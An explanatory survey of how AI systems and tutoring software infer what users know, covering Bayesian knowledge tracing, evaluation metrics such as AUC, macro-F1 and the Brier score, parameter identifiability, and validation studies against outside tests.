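# How accurately AI systems can infer what users know, and the risks that follow

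## What is being estimated and how accuracy is measured

User knowledge estimation means inferring what a person knows or believes from what they do. Tutoring programs do it from answers to exercises, recommender systems from choices and conversations, and chatbots from the wording of a message. The result is a user model, a system's representation of one user, which can be an explicit profile or a pattern in a neural network's activations. Much of the research comes from education, where estimating a learner's changing knowledge from a sequence of right and wrong answers is called knowledge tracing. The quality of the estimate matters whether a system uses it to tailor help or persuasion to the person.

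Suppose a smart ring shows that its wearer's resting heart rate was 20 beats per minute overnight, and the wearer asks a chatbot whether to call a doctor for a chest workup. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate its collection of 1,103 health questions from Reddit that physicians answered by correcting an assumption. The physician replied that the reading was probably wrong, since a person with that heart rate would be unresponsive.

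A system could infer from the one message that the wearer knows 20 is far too low but wrongly believes the ring measured correctly. It could also infer that the wearer could check that belief in a minute by counting a pulse at the wrist, but probably couldn't check what the chatbot went on to say about the causes of slow heart rhythms. These are all guesses, and the wearer may already distrust the ring and want reassurance.

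More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model could tailor health answers to a user's knowledge level, according to *OpenAI releases new model with health focus* in Becker's Hospital Review. To do this, the model has to estimate that level, and the estimate may be wrong.

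### Knowledge, belief, performance and expertise

A belief is anything a person takes to be true, correctly or not. Knowledge of a fact is a true belief held for good reasons. Knowledge of a skill, such as adding fractions, is the ability to do it reliably, and mastery is having that ability. Performance is what the person does, such as typing an answer or clicking an option.

Expertise is how much someone knows about a whole domain, and researchers usually measure it relative to other people. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, studied people who talked to a shopping assistant about laptops, bicycles and other products. They counted roughly the top fifth of scorers on a product-knowledge test as experts and the bottom fifth as novices. An "expert" by this measure scored higher than most other participants but might still know little about the products.

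Knowledge and belief are latent, so an observer has to infer them from performance, which is observable, and the inference can be wrong in both directions. A student who can't add fractions may pick the right option out of four (a guess), and one who can add them may misread a sign and answer incorrectly (a slip). *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* (Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the online-learning provider Khan Academy, adds accidental clicks and random answers from bored students as further sources of error.

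Right-or-wrong marking also lumps ignorance together with false belief. If one person has no idea what a resting heart rate of 20 means and another is convinced that it is normal for athletes, a quiz would mark both wrong, although they need different explanations. Kostric and colleagues avoided this by letting people rate each statement from "definitely true" to "definitely false", with "I don't know" as a separate option, so that someone who rated a false statement "definitely true" could be distinguished from someone who didn't know.

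### Evidence and ground truth

Graded answers are the standard evidence of what a user knows. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as a sequence of records, each containing an exercise, a mark for right or wrong, and side information such as response time. The marks are easy to process, but they cover only what the exercises test.

Free conversation covers more topics and takes no extra effort from the user, but people don't say everything they know. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) had language models estimate the knowledge of 27 people from years of workplace Slack messages, and they suggest that people rarely voice some of their knowledge in chat. Their instructions to the models make this problem worse because the lowest grade, "unknown", means "insufficient evidence of knowledge". An engineer who shares a link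 about a tool but never discusses it could get the same grade as a colleague who has never used it.

Timing is harder to interpret. A quick right answer may reflect fluency or a lucky guess, and a slow one may reflect difficulty or an interruption. Yamkovenko and colleagues discarded every response faster than 2 seconds or slower than 2,000; the median was 21 seconds. Typing behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. A long pause in the middle of "myocarditis" could mean the user is unsure about the heart condition or about the spelling.

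Researchers judge an estimate by comparing it with a ground truth. Nobody can directly observe what a real person knows, so the ground truth is always a substitute for that knowledge.

A test is the obvious way to measure what users know. Kostric and colleagues used 30 factual statements per product domain, which ChatGPT drafted and human experts checked. But test results can differ from actual knowledge because people guess correctly or make slips, and 30 statements cover only a small part of a domain. Learners are even harder to assess because their knowledge changes while the system is assessing it.

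Self-ratings are easier to collect than test scores and can cover any topic. In the Slack study, participants rated themselves from 0 to 100 on each term the models had extracted. But self-ratings record what people believe they know, and in Kostric and colleagues' data they correlated only weakly with test scores. A system that matched self-ratings perfectly would also reproduce any overconfidence in them.

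With a simulated user, the researcher sets the hidden state and so does not have to infer it. Slater and Baker, in *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, generated 51,030 sets of answers from simulated students with chosen rates of learning, guessing and slipping, and tested how well a standard model recovered those rates. The weakness is that such students behave exactly as the model assumes. Unlike in real classes, all the students in a dataset share the same rates, and every question tests exactly one skill.

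The same approach works for false beliefs. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) has a language model write patient questions around a planted misconception. It instructs the model to choose misconceptions hard enough to make a chatbot fail, so the failure rate on these questions can't be used to estimate the failure rate with ordinary patients.

### Scoring an estimate

Accuracy is the share of predictions that come true. If a tutor predicts 20 answers and 16 turn out as predicted, its accuracy is 80%. Most models output probabilities, so someone has to choose a cutoff, usually 0.5, above which the model counts as predicting a correct answer. Pelánek (2015) points out in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* that predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 then count as the same, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as opposites.

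AUC (area under the curve) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gave 0.9 and 0.6 to two answers that turned out right, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that turned out wrong. It ranked the right answer higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, all but 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 0.75.

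AUC is still the main measure in knowledge tracing. *MBP-KT* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new knowledge-tracing model because it remains reliable when one outcome is much more common than the other. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If all four predictions above were halved, the AUC would still be 0.75, although the model would now give every student less than a 50% chance. A tutor that declares mastery when a probability passes 95% needs that probability to be accurate, so Pelánek objects to using AUC as the only measure for models of skill.

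Macro-F1 suits estimates that sort people into groups. For one group, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the people correctly placed in the group, FP those wrongly placed in it and FN those wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the groups, so a small group weighs as much as a large one. Take eight novices and two experts, and a system that calls everybody a novice. Its accuracy is 80%. F1 is 0.89 for novices and 0 for experts, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44 and exposes the problem.

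Mean absolute error is the average difference between estimated and true scores, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low. If a system estimates 70, 40 and 90 for three people whose true scores are 80, 60 and 60, the differences are 10, 20 and 30, and the mean absolute error is 20 points. In Watanabe and Ishimaru's study, the best model was off by an average of about 21 points on the 0–100 scale, and the worst by about 33.

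Mean absolute error works for ratings but is misleading for right-or-wrong answers. Pelánek gives the example of a student who answers correctly 70% of the time. A model that always predicts the true figure, 0.7, has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that always predicts 0.9 has a lower expected error, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, even though its prediction is worse. Squaring each error before averaging fixes this, giving 0.21 for the model that predicts 0.7 and 0.25 for the one that predicts 0.9.

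Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If an AI tutor gives each of 40 student answers a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 32 should be correct, and if only 24 are, the tutor is overconfident. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell students apart, because a model that predicts the class average for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

The average squared miss, which forecasters call the Brier score, splits into parts that make this visible:

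Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the calibration error, resolution measures how far the average outcome in each group of predictions is from the overall average, and uncertainty depends only on the data. If a class gets 75% of answers right, predicting 0.75 every time gives a calibration error of 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A model that correctly splits the same answers into a half with a 95% chance of being right and a half with a 55% chance is just as well calibrated, but distinguishing the two halves raises its resolution to 0.04 and lowers its Brier score by the same amount, to 0.1475.

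### What a score needs to beat

If students in a class answer 75% of questions correctly, a program that always predicts "right" is 75% accurate without using any information about individual students. A model with 78% accuracy improves on that by three percentage points.

Yamkovenko and colleagues trained two neural networks on more than 100 million answers from a sixth-grade mathematics course, 71% of which were right. Both networks reached an AUC of 0.81, which is respectable for the field. They identified about 90% of the right answers but only about half of the wrong ones, which are the ones a teacher would most like to know about. Those rates imply an accuracy of roughly 77%, compared with 71% for always predicting "right".

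AUC's built-in baseline of 0.5 can be too easy to beat. In *Your model is predictive*, González-Brenes and Huang (2015) picked out the skills in a tutoring dataset for which their model had found no benefit from earlier correct answers. On those skills, the model's predictions reflected only how hard each skill was, but it still scored an AUC of 0.85, because knowing which skills are harder is enough to rank answers well across a whole course. They considered using skill difficulty as the baseline instead, but warned that it might reject some useful models too. Pelánek's *Measuring Predictive Performance of User Models* shows that AUC also behaves differently depending on whether researchers compute it over all the data, per skill or per student.

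The Slack study compares seven language models with one another but not with a constant guess. If self-ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 100, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points. The best model would then be slightly more accurate than the constant guess, and the worst would be clearly less accurate. The real ratings may well have been less evenly spread, which would change this baseline, but a 21-point error is hard to interpret without a baseline.

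When cases are rare, a low error rate among unflagged items can still mean that a large share of cases were missed. To check the automatic pipeline behind MedRedFlag, a physician read 60 questions it had left unflagged and found one it should have caught, which Sambara and colleagues report as a false negative rate under 2%. But the pipeline started from 33,090 questions and caught only about 1,100 cases. If it missed one in 60 of the remaining 32,000 or so, that would be more than 500 cases, so it may have missed around a third of the total. "Under 2%" therefore gives the wrong impression, although a single miss is far too little evidence for a precise estimate.

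### Three questions behind the word "accurate"

A claim that a system accurately estimates what users know could be an answer to any of these:

- Does the system predict the person's next answer?
- Does it recover the hidden state, meaning what the person actually knows or believes?
- Does acting on the estimate improve anything?

Most published scores measure how accurately a system predicts the next answer. *UIILD* (2022), which proposes a diagnostic model for tutoring systems, explains that researchers check predicted answers because nobody can judge mastery objectively. Liu and colleagues also call checking predicted answers the most popular way to evaluate an estimate of a knowledge state.

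A model that predicts students' answers well may still estimate their knowledge poorly. Yamkovenko and colleagues tested their networks on pairs of invented students who gave the same answers to the same questions in a different order. Both students got every question right on one skill and every question wrong on an unrelated one. Across many pairs of exercises, the final predictions for the two students differed by 0.28 on average. A gap that large is hard to defend if the predictions are supposed to measure knowledge.

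Slater and Baker simulated 5,000 students and gave a model of student knowledge the exact parameters that had generated the answers. Its estimate of when a student reached mastery still varied around the true moment with a standard deviation of about 1.4 practice questions, after allowing for the run of correct answers the model needs before it can be confident. That is probably accurate enough for a tutor, where an error means an exercise too many or too few.

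A model that predicts students' answers more accurately can still be less useful for teaching. González-Brenes and Huang compared two ways of dividing a mathematics course into skills, 27 broad ones or 90 narrow ones. The narrow division predicted answers better, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.69. They then used the students' past records to estimate how much practice a tutor would have assigned under each division if it stopped once the predicted chance of a right answer reached 60%. The narrow division would have given each student about 88 questions instead of 56, and the share of right answers afterwards was lower, 0.36 against 0.41. Replaying old records gives weaker evidence than a trial with real students, but it is enough to show that AUC can favour the wrong design.

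Chatbots can fail at this last step too. In one of Sambara and colleagues' examples, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe and asks how to remove the splinter that she thinks is making it red. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, swollen or increasingly painful, but then gave her instructions for doing so.

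## Estimating mastery of a skill from right and wrong answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) uses a student's series of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the student knows a skill. It then uses that estimate to predict the next answer. Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed BKT in the early 1990s for tutoring software that taught Lisp programming, adapting a scheme by Richard Atkinson. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an online lesson, it is still the most widely used knowledge-tracing algorithm at scale.

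A skill in BKT is small. In the Lisp tutor it was a single programming rule, such as using the command "car" to take the first item from a list. The course sections that Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, studied needed 54 such rules. At any moment a student either knows a given rule or doesn't, and four probabilities connect that hidden state to the answers:

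- Initial knowledge, L₀, is the chance that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- Learning, T, is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up during one exercise.
- Guess, G, is the chance of a right answer without the skill.
- Slip, S, is the chance of a wrong answer with it.

In the original version, students never forget, the four values are the same for every student, and a student is as likely to learn from a wrong answer as from a right one. Tutors usually count only the first attempt at each exercise and score a request for help as a wrong answer. A cautious student who asks for an unnecessary hint therefore gets a lower estimate.

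### The update after each answer

The tutor keeps one number per skill for each student, P(L), the probability that the student knows the skill. After each answer it revises that number with Bayes' rule, which weighs how well each hidden state explains the answer. After a right answer:

P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

After a wrong one:

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

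The tutor then adds the chance that the student learned the skill during the exercise:

P(L) for the next exercise = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

The chance of a right answer next time is the chance of knowing the skill and not slipping, plus the chance of not knowing it and guessing:

P(right) = P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G

Suppose the probability that a student already knows a skill is 0.36, and the probabilities of learning, guessing and slipping are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. A right answer could come from a student who knows the skill and doesn't slip (0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342) or from one who doesn't know it and guesses (0.64 × 0.30 = 0.192). After a right answer, the probability that the student knew the skill is therefore 0.342 / 0.534, or 0.64. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining probability (0.10 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036), which brings the estimate to 0.68.

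| Answers so far | P(L) after the answer | P(L) for the next exercise | Predicted chance of a right answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Right | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Right, right | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Right, wrong | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Right, right, right | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With these values, a wrong answer moves the estimate much further than a right one, because students who know the skill slip only 5% of the time, while students without the skill guess right 30% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, and a wrong answer divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

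The Lisp tutor counted a skill as mastered once the estimate reached 0.95. In the example, three right answers in a row reach that threshold, but a student who gets the second answer wrong then needs four more right answers.

Mastery of one skill doesn't guarantee success on a whole exercise. When the estimated probability of mastery is exactly 0.95, the chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.92. Corbett and Anderson's group predicted success on whole exercises by multiplying the chances for the separate steps. For five such steps, this gives about 0.65.

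Schools may not have time to let every student reach the threshold. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes an algebra tutor that moved students on after a maximum number of problems. At a Pittsburgh high school, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before reaching that limit.

### Fitting the parameters

Researchers normally estimate the four values from the records of earlier students. They can't count guesses and slips directly, because nobody knows which of those students had the skill at which moment. Instead, they calculate how probable the recorded answers would be under a given set of values. With the values above, the probability of two right answers in a row is 0.534 × 0.740, or about 0.40, and that of a right answer followed by a wrong one is about 0.14. Multiplying these probabilities across all students gives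 the likelihood, and the best-fitting values are the ones that make it largest.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) searches for the best-fitting parameter values by alternating between two steps. Starting from rough values, it first calculates how likely each student was to know the skill at each exercise, given that student's whole record. It then treats these probabilities as fractional counts. For example, a correct answer from a student with a 0.3 chance of not knowing the skill adds 0.3 to the tally of guesses. EM divides this tally by the expected number of answers given without the skill to get a new guess rate, and updates the other parameters in the same way. The two steps repeat until the values settle, but the final values may fit better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

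EM gives a single value for each parameter, called a point estimate. Full Bayesian inference combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, to give a range of values with a probability for each. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a software package that does this for BKT. The package draws thousands of plausible parameter sets, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

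Fitting Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) with full Bayesian inference takes longer than with expectation maximization (EM), but doesn't improve predictions. Pradhan and colleagues fitted BKT to 794,158 answers from the homework platform ASSISTments and tested it on students whose records they had left out of the fitting. EM took 3.35 seconds and full Bayesian inference took 822 seconds, but both had an AUC of 0.711.

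A point estimate can make a mastery decision look more secure than it is. In the example, the mastery estimate after one right answer would be 0.75 if the guess rate were 0.20 instead of 0.30, and 0.61 if it were 0.40. At 0.40, three right answers would bring the student only to 0.92, and the tutor would set another exercise. A tutor that stores only "guess = 0.30" has no record that the other values might fit the data almost as well.

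Uncertainty about the parameters is separate from the uncertainty that P(L) represents. If P(L) is 0.68, the student may or may not know the skill, and 0.68 may itself be wrong because the parameters are uncertain. In one of Pradhan and colleagues' simulated examples, the estimate for a student was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.06 before any answers, and 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.01 after one wrong answer.

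Uncertainty matters most when researchers compare groups. Pradhan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 688 sixth-graders solved 29 order-of-operations problems. The colours and spacing in the problems were neutral, fitted the correct order or conflicted with it. Conflicting colours lowered the estimated guess rate by 0.08 compared with neutral colours, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.12. The estimated difference in learning rate was zero to three decimal places, with an interval of about 0.01 either way. EM would also have estimated a difference for every parameter, but without intervals to show which differences could be noise.

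A fitted "guess rate" may not measure guessing, because quite different parameter values can sometimes fit the same answers. StanBKT caps guess and slip at 0.5 for this reason.

### Forgetting, different questions and different students

The simplest extension adds a forgetting rate, F, the chance that a student who knows the skill loses it before the next exercise. Only the learning step changes:

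P(L) for the next exercise = P(L | answer)(1 − F) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

With the forgetting rate F at 0.05, the estimate after one right answer in the example falls from 0.68 to 0.64. The estimate for the next exercise also can't exceed 1 − F, or 0.95, however many right answers the student gives. A tutor that requires more than 95% would therefore never declare mastery, so anyone who adds forgetting to a working tutor also has to reconsider its threshold. Adding forgetting does, however, bring BKT's predictive performance closer to that of newer neural networks on several datasets, according to Pradhan and colleagues' review of earlier comparisons.

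A second extension gives each question its own guess and slip rates. A student without the skill has about a 25% chance of picking the right one of four options but almost no chance of typing the right fraction. If the estimate starts at 0.36, a right answer raises it to 0.68 before the learning step with a guess rate of 0.25, and to 0.96 with a guess rate of 0.02. Zachary Pardos and Neil Heffernan developed a model of this kind in 2011. An earlier model by Ryan Baker and colleagues estimated guess and slip from the context of each answer. Both models need more data than standard BKT because they have more to estimate.

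Students also learn at different rates, so a tutor that uses average parameters for everyone underestimates what fast learners know and overestimates what slow learners know. As a result, fast learners get too much practice and slow learners get too little, even though they do more exercises than fast learners do.

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, found signs that students with the same mastery estimate can differ in what they know. They studied 25 students who had all practised until the tutor's estimated probability that they knew each skill reached 0.95. Students who had needed more exercises did worse on the final quiz (a correlation of −0.44), which shouldn't have happened if the tutor had brought them all to the same level. When Corbett and Anderson fitted the model separately to each group, average initial knowledge was 0.63 for students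 with higher quiz scores and 0.49 for those with lower scores. They cautioned that study habits or the move to an unfamiliar test environment might also explain part of the correlation.

The group's 1994 paper dealt with this by giving each student four weights, one for each type of parameter. A weight w multiplies the odds of the group value p:

adjusted p = pw / (1 − p + pw)

A learning weight of 2 doubles a student's odds of learning a skill, so the student would have a learning rate of 0.18 where the group had 0.10. One student's record is too short to fit each skill separately, so the tutor estimated the weights from the student's total errors on the required exercises. StanBKT's hierarchical version has much the same structure. It adds a personal or group adjustment to the log-odds of each parameter, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds, and pulls the adjustment towards zero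 when there is little data.

### Comparing mastery estimates with outside tests

Corbett and Anderson tested their estimates against exams that students took without the tutor's help. The last study in their 1995 paper followed 25 students through five sections of the Lisp course. Each student completed 38 required exercises, then kept practicing until the tutor's estimate for each skill reached 0.95, which took an average of 29 more exercises. Students took exams after the first, fourth and fifth sections. The 1994 study had a similar design with 20 students, except that its last section had a fixed number of exercises and no extra practice. Both studies used individual weights.

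| Study | Test | Predicted share correct | Actual share correct | Correlation across students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 1994 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 1994 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 1995 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1995 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 1995 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The average predictions are reasonably close, though nearly always too high. The correlations, which measure how well the predictions distinguished between students, are much less consistent. *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) cites only the 0.66 correlation from the last test of the 1995 study as evidence that the model predicted individual differences "quite accurately". The study's other two correlations were 0.24 and 0.36, which could be due to chance with 25 students.

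Some correlations were low partly because the first tests were easy, which left little variation in scores to predict. Practising to mastery also pushes every estimate to between 0.95 and 1, a range too narrow to distinguish well between students. The highest correlation, 0.81, came from the test that included a section without extra practice.

Students' simple error rates in the tutor predicted their test scores about as well as the model did, or better. In the 1994 study, error rates correlated with scores at −0.63 on the second test and −0.78 on the third, compared with 0.31 and 0.81 for the model's mastery estimates. On the second test, the errors contained information about students' knowledge that the mastery estimates had lost.

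Corbett's group also investigated why the predictions were too high. Lack of effort was unlikely, because students who scored below their predictions spent longer on the test. Forgetting also seemed unlikely, because how long ago a student had studied a topic made no difference. The best remaining explanation was that some students had learned shortcuts that worked only in the tutor, such as choosing a command because it was the only one not yet ticked on the progress display.

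Corbett and Bhatnagar therefore added a third state for students who have learned a rule that works in the tutor but not on the test. In a study of 16 students, a revised model that also used a measure of factual knowledge raised the correlation with the second test from 0.34 to 0.55, and with the third test from 0.57 to 0.81.

An experiment by the same researchers illustrates the problem with shortcuts. One group of students used the normal Lisp tutor, and another used a version that explained more about the data and commands. The two groups reached the mastery threshold for the same skills after almost the same number of exercises, about 40 and 39, but the first group scored 86% on the test and the second 96%. The tutor's estimate therefore missed a difference of ten percentage points in what the students could do without it.

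In an experiment that Corbett describes, 12 students who practised until they reached the mastery threshold scored 85% on a later test, compared with 68% for 10 students who stopped after a fixed set of problems. The first group also completed 40% more problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the estimates from the value of extra practice.

*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Scruggs, Baker and McLaren, 2019) reports a much larger test, in which 598 sixth-graders practised four decimal skills and then took a 43-question test. BKT's final estimates correlated with test scores at 0.44 for ordering decimals, 0.43 for placing them on a number line, 0.28 for completing a sequence and 0.49 for addition. The estimates therefore accounted for between 8% and 24% of the variation in scores (the squares of these correlations). The test had only four questions on sequences, which may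 be one reason every method did badly on that skill.

Scruggs and colleagues also tried averaging BKT's predicted chance of a right answer over all the problems a student had attempted. This raised the correlation to 0.65 for ordering and 0.52 for the number line, but didn't help with the other two skills. The average reflects how much trouble a student had, while the final estimate can be the same for someone who struggled for 30 problems and someone who needed five. The final estimate suits a tutor deciding when to stop, but the average may be better for a teacher who wants to know how a student will do next week.

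### Students whose true state is known

Researchers can use simulated students to check a fitted model against true values instead of a post-test. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students doing 30 problems, deleted a fifth of the answers at random and fitted the model to the rest. The estimated learning rate was 0.047, compared with a true value of 0.04. The estimated forgetting rate was 0.022, more than double the true value of 0.01 and over two standard deviations away from it, so their statement that StanBKT recovered the true parameters overstates the result. The deletions may partly explain the error, since a student can learn or forget during a problem that is missing from the data. They also did not check whether the model identified which students had mastered the skill.

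Zhang and MacLellan, in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, used more realistic learners. Their 30 simulated students were programs that learned to add and multiply fractions from examples and feedback, so they didn't follow BKT's assumptions. With default parameters, BKT stopped practice after fewer than five problems of each type, while a simple rule that required three right answers in a row stopped it after 16 to 24.

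When Zhang and MacLellan looked at the error rates, they found that BKT had seemed far more efficient because the tutor was declaring mastery too early. For one skill, it began doing so when students were still getting 77% of answers wrong. The cause was a programming mistake that gave a student who completed any one step of a problem credit for all the skills in that type of problem. Summer-school workshops had used the same code for two years without anyone noticing the mistake.

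The experiment is better evidence about the software than about BKT. The simulated students had no simple "known" state to look up, so Zhang and MacLellan judged mastery with a second statistical model. One result is useful for new tutors, which have no student records to fit. Learning rates fitted to the simulated students correlated at about 0.65 with those fitted to real students, although guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation.

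## Checking whether the model's parameters mean what they are called

The best-fitting parameter values make students' recorded answers as probable as possible, but the values labelled "guess" and "learning" may not measure guessing and learning. A tutor that uses these values to decide who has mastered a skill relies on those labels being accurate.

### Three models with the same average curve

*Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) compares three sets of BKT values that share a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05 but differ in guess rate and initial knowledge. The three sets predict the same share of right answers at every exercise, yet they imply very different numbers of students who know the skill.

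| Guess rate | Initial knowledge | Share right, exercise 1 | Share right, exercise 10 | Share who know the skill, exercise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The set with a guess rate of 0.30 comes from the worked example in the previous section. A guess rate of 0.53 looks odd, but it resembles the rates for Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, a program that listened to children reading aloud. Its speech recogniser often accepted misread words as correct, and BKT can account for such errors only through the guess rate.

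The curves coincide because of how BKT averages over a class. With each exercise, a share T of the students who don't yet know the skill learn it. By exercise n, the share who still don't know it is therefore (1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹. Students who know the skill answer correctly with probability 1 − S, and the others with probability G. The class as a whole therefore falls short of 1 − S by the share who don't know the skill, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities:

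P(right at exercise n) = (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, pointed out that this curve depends on only three quantities: S, T and the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). The guess rate G and initial knowledge L₀ appear only in the product, so a higher guess rate combined with lower initial knowledge can produce the same curve. In Beck and Chang's example, the product is about 0.42 in all three cases: 0.95 × 0.44, 0.65 × 0.64 and 0.42 × 0.99.

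A tutor would treat the same student differently depending on which set it used. After one right answer, the estimated probability that the student knows the skill at the next exercise is 1.00 with a guess rate of zero, 0.68 with a guess rate of 0.30 and 0.12 with a guess rate of 0.53. If the tutor declares mastery at 0.95, the student needs one right answer with the first set, three in a row with the second and eight in a row with the third.

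Beck and Chang concluded that no amount of performance data could show which set of parameters was correct. They also criticised earlier work, some of it on the Reading Tutor, for treating accurate predictions of students' answers as evidence that the estimates of their knowledge were accurate. That criticism holds even if one doesn't accept their example.

### Telling the models apart by whole answer sequences

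Ten years later, Doroudi and Brunskill replied in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2017) that the example doesn't show an identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values could have produced the distribution of the data. The data for BKT are each student's whole sequence of answers, and the average curve leaves out most of that information.

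BKT is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and affects what an observer sees. Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing result about such models to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters.

Two answers per student are enough to separate Beck and Chang's three sets:

| Guess rate | Chance of a right answer after a right one | Chance of a right answer after a wrong one | Students per 1,000 with both right |
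|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 505 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 395 |
| 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 309 |

If nobody guesses, everyone who gets the first answer right knows the skill and will get the second wrong only through a slip. With a guess rate of 0.53 and almost no initial knowledge, the first answer is mostly luck and hardly helps to predict the second. Overall, about 0.57 or 0.58 of second answers are still right under all three parameter sets, so the average curve doesn't show this difference.

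In a 2017 revision of the 2013 paper, Van de Sande reached the same conclusion from the update equations. The update after a right answer contains the guess rate, G, and the update after a wrong answer contains 1 − G. If G changes, no change in the other parameters can compensate in both equations at once, so all four parameters matter as long as the records contain both right and wrong answers.

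The choice of fitting method therefore matters. Some BKT software has fitted the parameters by minimising the squared differences between predictions and answers. With many students, according to van de Sande, this amounts to fitting the average curve, and the ambiguity returns. Van de Sande recommends maximising the likelihood of the individual sequences instead, as EM does.

The result needs conditions because students' answers don't always contain enough information to estimate the parameters. If every student already knows the skill, nobody guesses, so the data contain no information about the guess rate. If G equals 1 − S, students answer equally well with and without the skill, so their answers contain no evidence of whether they know it. The records also need to be long enough. Two answers per student allow four possible records, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers,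 too few to estimate BKT's four parameters.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. In a class of 30, the three sets predict that about 15, 12 and 9 students will get both answers right. Chance typically moves each count by two or three, so a teacher with one class couldn't use these counts to distinguish the sets reliably. Derrick Coetzee, in the collection *BKT20y workshop* (Yudelson, González-Brenes and Mozer, 2014), found that the error in recovered BKT parameters shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

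### Parameters that fit the data but contradict their names

A parameter can measure something other than what it is named for, even with unlimited data and a unique best fit. Doroudi and Brunskill use the term "semantic model degeneracy" for cases where the best-fitting parameter values are inconsistent with the ideas behind the model. They argue that earlier researchers confused this with a lack of identifiability, and that it does occur when people fit BKT, unlike the supposed identifiability problem.

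In the crudest case, the model predicts that students without the skill will do better than students with it. This happens whenever the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, which a developer who looks at the parameters will spot at once. With a guess rate of 0.7 and a slip rate of 0.5, a right answer lowers the estimated probability that a student has the skill from 0.50 to 0.42, before the learning step.

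A wrong assumption about how people learn can produce a less obvious case. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated students who improve gradually, not in the single step that BKT assumes. Their chance of a right answer after i exercises follows a smooth curve,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

where θ is the student's starting ability and γ the speed of learning. Starting ability varied around −2, and γ was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.10 for fast ones. A student with θ = −2 starts with a 12% chance of a right answer. After 20 exercises, that chance has risen to 27% for a slow learner and 50% for a fast one.

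Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to 200 simulated students of each kind, with 20 answers per student. They searched a fine grid covering every combination of values, so an unlucky starting point for the search can't explain the results. The fitted slip rate was 0.45 for slow learners and 0.44 for fast ones. Taken literally, these rates mean that students who know the skill answer incorrectly almost half the time.

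BKT has only two levels of performance, so it approximates gradual improvement with a jump from a low level to a higher one. In these records the higher level was about 55% right, because many students were still partway through learning. BKT labels that level "knows the skill" and counts the remaining 45% as slips, although none of these students were slipping in the ordinary sense.

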